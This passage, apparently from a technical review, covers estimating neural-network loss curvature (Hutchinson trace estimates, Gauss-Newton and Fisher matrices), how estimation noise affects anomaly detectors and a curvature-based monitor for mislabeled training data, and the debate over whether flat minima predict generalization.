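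*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a bound on the size of R, the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The bound shrinks with the model's errors and reaches zero when the model fits the data perfectly. For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Estimating its trace therefore takes fewer random vectors than estimating the Hessian's when the Hessian's positive and negative eigenvalues largely cancel, but the estimate cannot reveal negative curvature.

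Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix affects some summary statistics more than others. Dauphin and colleagues show that in ordinary ReLU networks, as software implements them, the difference between the two matrices, R, has a zero diagonal. The Gauss-Newton matrix therefore has the same trace as the computed Hessian, though their norms and eigenvalues can differ.

The Fisher matrix is the average of gg', where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a label drawn from its own predictions. For squared error and cross-entropy, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The *empirical* Fisher uses the true labels instead. Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher, because the true labels don't come from the model. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes the empirical Fisher as considerably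 less useful as a curvature matrix than the Fisher.

The tiny network with two separate weights illustrates the differences. At weights (3, 1), its output is 3 and the target is 1.

| Matrix | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 10 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Gauss-Newton or Fisher | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Empirical Fisher | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | 10 | 9.1 | 9 |

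Here the empirical Fisher is the Gauss-Newton matrix multiplied by the squared error, which is 4. If the output were exactly right, the empirical Fisher would be zero regardless of the curvature. A detector that uses it to score individual inputs may therefore flag memorized examples only because their loss is low.

In their inter-layer study, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measured the dropped part in small networks, taking derivatives with respect to activations rather than parameters. After training, its norm was about 0.2 times that of the Gauss-Newton part in a ReLU network with layer normalization, and about 0.5 times in a GELU network. Before training, the GELU ratio was 2.3. In a model with one attention head and 785 parameters, the ratio was 69 for the block linking queries and keys, the two sets of activations that attention compares. These ratios may not carry over to parameter curvature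 or to large language models, but they make it unsafe to assume that the dropped part is small in attention layers.

Diagonal approximations drop all interactions between weights. An exact diagonal would still give the correct trace, but fast methods only approximate the diagonal. AdaHessian multiplies each entry of a random vector z by the matching entry of Hz, where H is the Hessian. The result is correct on average, and its entries add up to the ordinary Hutchinson estimate of the trace. HesScale passes second derivatives backward through the layers and ignores the off-diagonal terms at each step. Averaging over random vectors cannot remove the resulting error, because HesScale uses none.

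*Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with exact diagonals on networks with three hidden layers of 32 units. HesScale was more accurate than AdaHessian, even when AdaHessian averaged over 50 vectors. However, the comparison summed the absolute errors of individual entries, so positive and negative errors could not cancel as they can in a trace, and the experiment doesn't establish which method estimates the trace better.

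### Checks that expose each error

The standard error across test vectors reveals none of these problems, so each needs its own check. Most take only a few extra products.

| Source of error | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sampling, for a trace | Use several vectors on each of several batches | Batch averages differ by much more than their standard errors |
| Batch sampling, for the largest eigenvalue | Measure the curvature along the same direction on a second batch | The value drops sharply |
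| Finite differences | Halve and double the step, keeping the same vectors | The estimate changes noticeably |
| ReLU kinks | Double a small random change to the weights | The squared gradient change grows less than fourfold |
| Shared weights | Compare Hz with a finite difference that moves all uses of a weight together | The two disagree |
| Normalization or dropout | Score one input twice with the same vector, alone and alongside other inputs | The score changes |
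| Low precision | Repeat a few products in higher precision | The result changes |
| Gauss-Newton matrix G | Compute Hz and Gz for the same vectors | Hz − Gz is long compared with Hz |

The last check compares whole vectors because two matrices can have the same trace and still differ greatly, as the ReLU case shows. A second way to handle kinks is to train a comparison network with Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Itin shows that with a smooth activation, the computed Hessian gives the correct second-order change on average.

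A researcher can also build a small version of the network with a few hundred parameters, compute its full Hessian one column at a time, and compare the result with the estimator's output. This can expose mistakes in the random-vector code. But if both calculations use the same automatic differentiation, both will miss the kinks, so this comparison cannot replace the step-doubling check.

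## When is a noisy estimate good enough to raise an alarm?

A detector can work with estimates that are too crude for measuring curvature, because it only has to tell anomalous cases from normal ones. Their scores overlap partly because the test vectors are random, but also because even exact traces vary across normal inputs, models and training runs. Estimation noise makes detection much worse only if it is large compared with this natural variation.

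### From estimation error to missed anomalies

The separation, written d', is the distance between the mean scores of anomalous and normal cases, in standard deviations. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal one then has mean d' and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2),

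where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Noise from the test vectors leaves both means unchanged but widens both groups. Let σ² be the natural variance of the exact score and v the variance of an estimate from one vector. With s vectors, the ratio of noise variance to natural variance is θ² = v/(sσ²), and the separation shrinks to

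d'/√(1 + θ²).

Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give the same relation in terms of the AUROC and credit it to Faraggi.

Suppose the exact scores have a separation of 2, and the noise from ten vectors has the same variance as the natural spread. If 1 percent of normal cases exceed the threshold, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the detector catches a fraction Φ(d' − 2.33) of the anomalies.

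| Test vectors | Noise variance / natural variance | d' | AUROC | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Exact score | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |

Going from 10 vectors to 100 nearly doubles the catch rate, but the next 900 vectors add only three percentage points. Even with exact scores, the detector misses 63 percent of the anomalies, because their scores overlap with those of normal cases.

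Reducing the noise variance to a tenth of the natural variance takes 10v/σ² vectors, where v is the noise variance with one vector and σ² is the natural variance. The remaining noise lowers the separation by only about 5 percent. In the worked example with ten outliers and a trace of 1,500, v is about 50,000. The detector then needs 200 vectors if the exact traces of normal cases have a standard deviation of 50, ten if it is 224, and one if it is 750. Estimating the trace to within 5 percent took 35 vectors, which is too few in the first case and far more than needed in the last.

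The threshold has to be set using scores as noisy as those the detector will produce in use. In this example, if a researcher uses nearly exact scores to set the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate and then runs the detector with ten random vectors, the rate rises to 5 percent.

An error that shifts every score by the same amount does not harm detection, as long as the shift is the same in calibration and in use. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, a simulation study of tests for infection, found that random error lowered the AUROC, while shifting all results equally had little or no effect. A detector can therefore tolerate a finite-difference step that adds the same bias to every input's score, but a bias that depends on the input can reorder the scores. Using the same test vectors for similar cases also helps, because their scores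 then share part of the error.

### When more vectors stop helping

To find out whether noise is the problem, a researcher can score each case twice with independent vectors. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance. Subtracting it from the observed variance among normal cases leaves the natural variance, and the formula gives the AUROC that unlimited vectors would reach. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 and the noise variance equals the natural variance, unlimited vectors would raise the AUROC only to 0.64, so the researcher needs a different score. If the scores come from batches of data, the second score should also use a new batch, because more vectors do not reduce batch noise.

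Rosner and colleagues applied this kind of correction to a urine test for recent painkiller use, to see how well it identified women with poor kidney function. Three repeated measurements per woman showed considerable noise, but correcting for it raised the AUROC only from 0.589 to between 0.611 and 0.618. In their simulations with skewed scores, a correction that assumed normal distributions gave confidence intervals that contained the true AUROC too rarely, so they use a rank-based transformation of the scores. For positive scores such as norms, taking logarithms is simpler and often reduces the skew. It doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

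In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) detect machine-written text by measuring the average drop in log-probability when a passage is rewritten. They show that this score approximates a Hutchinson estimate of the trace of an input Hessian, with each rewrite acting as a test vector. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) varied the number of rewrites and the size of T5, the language model that produces them, and reported AUROCs averaged over six language models and three kinds of text.

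| Rewrites per passage | Larger rewriting model (T5-3B) | Smaller rewriting model (T5-large) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.779 |
| 20 | 0.896 | 0.811 |
| 50 | 0.914 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.921 | 0.845 |

The noise formula matches all of these results to within about 0.002, using two fitted numbers per column, the AUROC without noise and the noise of a single rewrite. The fitted AUROCs for unlimited rewrites are 0.93 and 0.86, so even unlimited rewrites from the smaller model would probably do slightly worse than ten from the larger one.

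Changing the score also helped more than adding rewrites. Su and colleagues' detector uses the same rewrites but compares each word's rank in the language model's predictions instead of its probability. With the larger rewriting model, it reached 0.914 with ten rewrites, while DetectGPT needed fifty to reach the same value.

### Rare anomalies and strict thresholds

Suppose one case in a thousand is anomalous. A million cases then include 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 normal cases, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces 9,990 false alarms. With ten vectors, the detector in the first table catches 181 anomalies, so about 2 percent of its alarms are real. With exact scores it catches 372, but still only about 4 percent of its alarms are real.

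A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real but catches fewer anomalies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the exact score produces about 100 false alarms and catches 43 anomalies, so 30 percent of its alarms are real. The ten-vector estimate catches only 11 anomalies, about a quarter as many as the exact score, compared with half as many at the looser threshold.

At strict thresholds, the false-alarm rate also depends on rare, extreme errors. A Gaussian distribution underestimates how often these occur when a few eigenvalues dominate and skew the estimates upward. The next table assumes that all normal cases have the same true trace and that the detector averages estimates from ten random vectors with Gaussian entries. The first column shows the false-alarm rate a researcher would expect after setting the threshold from the mean and standard deviation alone.

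| Expected false-alarm rate | Actual rate, ten equal outliers (the worked example) | Actual rate, one dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.81% |
| 1 in a million | 30 in a million | 530 in a million |

With more vectors, the errors come closer to a normal distribution. With 100 vectors, the last column would equal the middle one. Setting the threshold from the observed scores of non-anomalous cases avoids assuming that the errors are normally distributed, but a false-alarm rate of one in a million then requires several million such cases.

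More checks produce more false alarms. A monitor that tests 20 layers independently, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per test, has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If it repeats these tests 117 times during a training run, it performs 2,340 tests and can expect 23 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the run at 1 percent requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 234,000 per test, or a threshold of 4.45 standard deviations. An anomaly with a separation of 2 exceeds that threshold in fewer than 1 percent of tests. Scores from neighboring layers and nearby times are often correlated, so the actual number of false alarms depends on the network, and researchers have to measure it on whole normal runs.

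### Spending more vectors on suspicious cases

Most cases in a large stream are normal and score well below the threshold, so they don't need accurate estimates. A two-stage detector scores every case with a few random vectors, then uses more on the cases that look suspicious.

For the detector in the first table, suppose the first stage uses ten vectors per case and passes on the highest-scoring 10 percent of cases. The second stage adds 90 vectors for each of these and averages over all 100. Together, the two stages use an average of 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 vectors per case.

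| Scheme | Average vectors per case | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 19 vectors for every case | 19 | 24% |
| Two stages | 19 | 32% |
| 100 vectors for every case | 100 | 34% |

The two-stage scheme achieves nearly the full benefit of 100 vectors with a fifth of the computation. It needs its own final threshold, because cases that pass the first stage tend to have estimates that were raised by chance. In this example, a typical flagged normal case scores above the normal mean, and noise accounts for half of the difference.

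Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, analyze a version with many stages. The first stage measures a long list of values, most of them zero, and drops those whose noisy measurement is negative. This removes about half of the zeros but few of the real signals. Each later stage repeats the process on the values that remain, dividing its part of the measurement budget among them so that each gets a more precise measurement.

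When every value is measured once with equal precision, finding nearly all the signals with few false discoveries requires a signal strength that grows with the length of the list. For a thousand signals among a million values, the theoretical limit is about 3.7 standard deviations of the noise. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with the same total measurement budget, their procedure needs a strength that grows arbitrarily slowly with the length of the list. Detecting whether the list contains any signals takes a fixed strength, regardless of its length.

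These results assume that all normal inputs have the same true trace, so more measurement eventually separates them from the anomalies. But if a normal input's true trace is high, its estimate will still be high after 10,000 vectors. If every stage estimates the same trace, adding stages therefore cannot raise the catch rate in the example above 37 percent.

A second stage can do better if it uses different evidence. The two-stage detector above flags about 320 real anomalies and 9,990 normal cases per million. Suppose a slower test, such as human review, keeps 90 percent of the real anomalies and 1 percent of the normal cases. That leaves about 290 real anomalies and 100 false alarms, so about three quarters of the final alarms are real. The trace estimate is useful because it reduces a million cases to about 10,000, even though only about 3 percent of its alarms are correct.

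### A monitor for training on wrong labels

In May 2026, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh published a monitor for memorized wrong labels, which applies many of these ideas to training runs. They tested it with three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-11) and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. For each of the six combinations, they trained 20 networks on clean labels and ten at each of three noise levels, with 25, 40 or 60 percent of the labels wrong.

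Every 100 training steps, the monitor estimates the trace of the parameter Hessian for each layer using ten random-sign vectors. Each vector covers the whole network, so one Hessian-vector product gives an estimate for every layer. The program multiplies the vector by the full Hessian, then takes the dot product of each layer's part of the result with the matching part of the original vector. Terms that link different layers average to zero, but they add noise that the paper's variance formula for a single layer leaves out.

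The monitor compares each trace estimate with those from the clean runs at the same training step. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation to get a score z. That standard deviation includes the noise from the vectors and the batches, so a threshold on z already accounts for it.

An alarm depends on evidence accumulated over many checks. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at zero and follows the rule

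S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5).

A second total uses −z to catch unusually low traces. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a threshold, which was between 7.1 and 8.4 depending on the network and dataset. In a normal run, subtracting 0.5 at each check pulls the totals back toward zero. If the trace stays one standard deviation too high, the first total grows by 0.5 per check on average and reaches 7.3 after about 15 checks. If the trace stays three standard deviations too high, the total reaches 7.3 after about three checks.

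Bolshim and Kugaevskikh chose each threshold so that clean runs would average 1,000 checks before a false alarm. The monitored runs lasted 117 checks, or about 30 epochs, which implies a false alarm in about 11 percent of clean runs. They tested each clean run against a reference that excluded it.

| Network and data | False alarms in 20 clean runs | Mean epoch of alarm, 25% wrong labels | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
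|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 179 of the 180 runs with wrong labels. The one it missed was a VGG-11 run on CIFAR-10 with 25 percent wrong labels. It raised false alarms in 16 of the 120 clean runs, or 13 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 21 percent), which is consistent with the planned 11 percent. Changing the 0.5 in the rule to 0.25 or 1, or the target of 1,000 checks to 500 or 2,000, left both rates within their statistical uncertainty.

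The false-alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use. If one training run in a hundred had badly corrupted labels, only about 7 percent of alarms would be real. Over 1,000 checks at the same threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63 percent.

The early alarms also raise doubts about what the monitor detects. By the second epoch, a network has seen each image only once or twice, probably too few times to have memorized many wrong labels. The monitor may instead be detecting the wrong labels themselves, which change the loss and its curvature from the start of training.

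If so, a signal that takes much less compute might work as well. If the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 are spread evenly over the other nine classes, a network that has memorized nothing can't get its average training loss below about 1.1 with 25 percent wrong labels, or about 2.0 with 60 percent. With clean labels the loss can approach zero. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh say that the loss and the gradient norm separate healthy from unhealthy training only weakly, but they did not test either on these runs, and they leave a comparison with validation loss and gradient norms to a later paper. For now, the result shows that curvature can identify these runs but gives no evidence that curvature is necessary.

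Bolshim and Kugaevskikh refer to a companion preprint for the size of the effect in each layer and the full sensitivity results. Their inter-layer study appears to be that preprint, and its archived version reports six experiments, none of them on wrong labels. In it, they present changes in their inter-layer curvature measures as descriptive, not as established indicators of a phase transition in training.

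They estimate that the monitor adds at most 10 percent to training time for networks of up to about 50 million parameters. With ten Hessian-vector products every 100 steps, that is possible if each product takes about as long as computing a gradient. In the JAX timings from ICLR Blogposts, a product takes two to three times as long, which would add roughly 20 to 30 percent.

The larger expense is the reference set, which requires 20 training runs with labels known to be clean for every combination of network and dataset. A different learning-rate schedule would probably require new runs, since the schedule affects how the trace normally changes during training. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh argue that a detector without any clean reference is mathematically ill-posed, because the trace changes throughout training even when nothing is wrong. For a large language model that a company can afford to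 train only once, the reference set would cost twenty times as much as the run being monitored.

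## Does the curvature of the loss say anything about what a network does?

An accurate curvature estimate is useful to a detector only if the curvature depends on how the network behaves. The longest-running test of this dependence concerns generalization, or how well a trained network performs on new data. Since the 1990s, many researchers have expected networks to generalize better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than at a sharp one. The dispute over this idea has exposed several ways that a correct curvature value can be misleading, and they apply equally to a detector that uses parameter curvature.

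### The case for flat minima

One argument is that a network at a flat minimum can be written down in fewer digits, because coarsely rounding its weights leaves the loss almost unchanged. Statistical theory favors models with short descriptions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made this argument in the 1990s. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they also warned that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that the minimum should be equally flat for every parameter. A second argument is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a small shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

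The best-known evidence comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), in which Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. All six had higher test accuracy with small batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the largest rise in loss. Sharpness was roughly 9 to 220 times as high after large-batch training as after small-batch training. The loss rose steeply along only a small share of directions, about 5 percent in one example. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of sharp minima.

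Later work cast doubt on that explanation. Large batches also mean fewer weight updates per pass through the data, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments that closed the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues in which sharpness measures predicted generalization best out of more than 40 measures tested. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman trained image networks of increasing width on data with some wrong labels. The Hessian trace and the test error both peaked near the width at which a network could just fit all the training data, then fell. The researchers also proved that near a minimum, the trace helps bound how sensitive the loss is to changes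 in the input.

Supporters also point to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues designed to lower the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes SAM's gains as consistent across diverse architectures and datasets. Supporters consider this stronger evidence than a correlation, because a method meant to produce flatness improves accuracy.

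### Different curvature, same function

The two-weight network from earlier computes f(x) = abx and has loss ½(ab − 1)². The second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + b². Whenever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the network returns its input unchanged.

| Weights (a, b) | Output | Hessian trace | Learning-rate limit | Loss after b rises by 0.01 |
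|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| (100, 0.01) | x | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

These three networks give the same output for every input, so the differences in their traces contain no information about generalization, memorization or hidden triggers. The curvature still correctly describes how each network responds to training steps and to errors in its weights. At each of these minima, the trace equals the largest eigenvalue, because the other eigenvalue is zero.

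*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) proved that the problem is general in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue are arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, the same method can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

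Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature does not help. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite around every minimum of such a network, except degenerate ones where a layer's weights are all zero. They did not find a similar failure for a version of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches only a random subspace.

### Corrections for rescaling

The most common reply is to measure changes to each weight relative to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) study this approach, called adaptive sharpness, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. For small changes, its average-case version is proportional to the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ over all weights wᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. For f(x) = abx, the sum is a²b² + b²a², which is 2 for all three pairs in the table.

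The Hutchinson estimator can estimate this sum without extra matrix-vector products. It multiplies each entry of a random-sign vector by the matching weight to get a vector u, then averages u'Hu over random draws. The earlier error formulas still apply, with the rescaled Hessian in place of H.

Adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by the rescalings that normalization layers allow, but it still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging the outputs makes it more confident and drives both the loss and the sharpness toward zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also test a version that normalizes the outputs first.

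Transformers have further symmetries. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that meaningful sharpness measures for them must take these into account. In attention, for example, two vectors called the query and the key matter only through their dot product, so rotating both together doesn't change the network's output. Suppose the loss is ½(q·k − 1)² and q = k = (1, 0). The adaptive sum is 2, but it falls to 1 when both vectors turn by 45 degrees. The ordinary trace stays at 2, so the correction for rescaling has made the measure depend on rotation.

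Replacing an exact measure with an easier one can introduce further error. For example, some researchers replace relative flatness, which combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights, with an upper bound. Opazo (2026) examines this bound in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last layer shifts all class scores equally. This changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the exact relative flatness, but it can increase the bound without limit. Even setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention, doubles the bound on average compared with centering the rows.

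Subtracting the mean row fixes this, though in one set of networks the corrected bound was still more than 100 times the exact value. In ordinary trained image networks, the uncorrected bound started only 10 to 12 percent above the corrected one. In five training runs, Opazo also raised the uncorrected bound about a hundredfold without changing the predictions, and the networks began to generalize at exactly the same time as before.

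*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights, because rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. This reasoning holds for weights before a normalization layer, where doubling them raises their norm but lowers the curvature of the loss. It doesn't hold for f(x) = abx, because a² + b² is both the Hessian's trace and the squared norm, so they rise together.

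In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) defend flatness, measured by a soft rank of the Hessian. A typical soft rank counts each eigenvalue h as h/(h + c) for a small constant c, so large eigenvalues add almost 1 and tiny ones almost 0. With c = 0.01, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) score nearly the same, 0.995 and 0.9999. They prove that their measure captures the expected gap between training and test loss under certain conditions, including that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also find it reliable more broadly if the model is not overconfident.

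### Large tests of the idea

Ordinary training would probably never produce the rescaled networks, so a defender of flat minima could call them artificial. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) avoided this objection in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* by changing only ordinary training settings, mostly on an image network without batch normalization.

| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
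|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | Falls | Levels off |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | Falls | Does not improve, and can fall |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | Falls | About the same |
| Excessive dropout | Falls | Can fall |
| Batch normalization added, large batches | Does not fall | Rises at high learning rates |

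The small-batch results fit the flat-minimum account. The other rows show that a lower eigenvalue and better accuracy can each occur without the other. Kaur and colleagues also point out that SAM in practice penalizes an approximation based on the gradient's size, so its success is only indirect evidence about the Hessian.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether correcting sharpness for rescaling restores its link to test error. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if sharper models always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower error. The correlation was close to zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent.

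They then trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those with the same augmentation.

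Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate than with test error. High learning rates tend to produce flatter networks and often help when training from scratch, but during fine-tuning they can damage features the pretrained model has already learned. Among the original CLIP image model and 71 fine-tuned copies, the flatter networks did worse on unusual images such as sketches.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared training methods using the same starting weights and data order, with ten seeds per method. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Despite the name, a higher relative flatness value means a sharper minimum.

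| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest network performed worst on new data, and SAM increased the sharpness it was designed to reduce. Part of the large increase in sharpness with augmentation may come from lower confidence, since those networks fit the training data less completely and cross-entropy curvature shrinks as predictions approach certainty. On a harder dataset, however, SAM alone made networks slightly flatter on both measures used.

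A simpler experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests why sharpness is ambiguous. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together raised the sharpness, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. Training on random labels raised it much more. High curvature can therefore accompany either memorized errors or a correct solution that requires fine distinctions.

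Theoretical results from 2026 also count against single-number summaries of curvature. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that a guarantee based only on an upper limit on the trace becomes vacuous when that limit is too high. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study training at high learning rates, where the weights keep moving instead of settling at one point. Their bound on the generalization error depends on the full Hessian spectrum, and they argue that neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue can replace it. Curvature may still matter for generalization, but the full spectrum is much harder to estimate than either of those numbers.

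### Pictures of the loss landscape

Many papers illustrate flatness by plotting the loss as a surface over two random directions in weight space. Near a minimum, the curvature along a random direction of length 1 is a one-vector Hutchinson estimate of the Hessian's trace, divided by the number of weights. In the worked example, with ten outlier eigenvalues of 50, this is about 0.00015. A step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.000075 along a typical random direction and by 25 along an outlier's eigenvector.

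Such a plot can also make a saddle look like a minimum. Suppose all but ten of the 10 million eigenvalues are −0.0000485. The loss still curves upward along 47 percent of random directions, because in those directions the ten large positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones.

Rescaling distorts these plots too, because a step of fixed length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. In 2018, Li and colleagues introduced filter normalization, which scales each filter's part of the random direction to the length of that filter's weights. If each weight of f(x) = abx is treated as a filter, a step t changes a to a(1 ± t) and b to b(1 ± t). The product ab then changes by the same factor whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so the plots match.

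A filter-normalized plot still shows the loss along only two directions out of millions, and Yao and colleagues consider it hard to draw conclusions from so few. They plotted the loss along the two leading Hessian eigenvectors and checked the plots against the Hessian's trace and full spectrum. Removing batch normalization made the loss sharper in their deeper networks, as is commonly believed, but flatter in a 20-layer network. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that plots made with Li and colleagues' method often showed wider valleys for regularized networks, although the same networks were sharper by the rescaling-invariant measures.

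### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the region of low loss around a minimum shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to εᵏ, where k is the coefficient. If a network has d weights and the loss curves upward in every direction, k is d/2. Degenerate minima, where some directions are flat, have lower coefficients.

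The coefficient can differ between minima that have the same Hessian. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. Rescaling the weights also does not change the coefficient. For f(x) = abx, it is 1/2 at every pair of weights with ab = 1, because the loss rises in only one direction.

Researchers estimate it with a random walk called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the program moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a batch, pulls them back toward the trained weights with strength γ, and adds random noise. If nβ sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the noise, the estimate is

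nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the trained weights).

The estimate depends on these settings, although the exact coefficient does not. Where the loss is quadratic and the steps are small, a direction with curvature h adds ½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ)) to the estimate. The sum over directions is half of a soft rank, and a larger γ shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions most. In the worked example, the exact coefficient is 5 million. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, which would give an estimate of about 1.15 million. The estimate would be about 15,000 with γ = 1, a value used in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), and about 3,000 with γ = 5, which *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses in one experiment.

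These figures assume that the walk runs long enough to settle. At the first study's step size of 0.00005, that would take millions of steps along the bulk directions. The study uses eight walks of 4,000 steps each, on models different from the one in the worked example, and chooses a step size by looking for a range in which the estimate stops changing.

A step that is too large makes the walk diverge. The largest stable step for f(x) = abx is 50 times smaller at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so rescaling the weights affects the sampler even though it leaves the coefficient unchanged. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* reports that some walks "blew up" in this way. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used the same settings everywhere, and some walks moved to a region of lower loss. This produced negative estimates, which are impossible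 for the true coefficient. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer walks.

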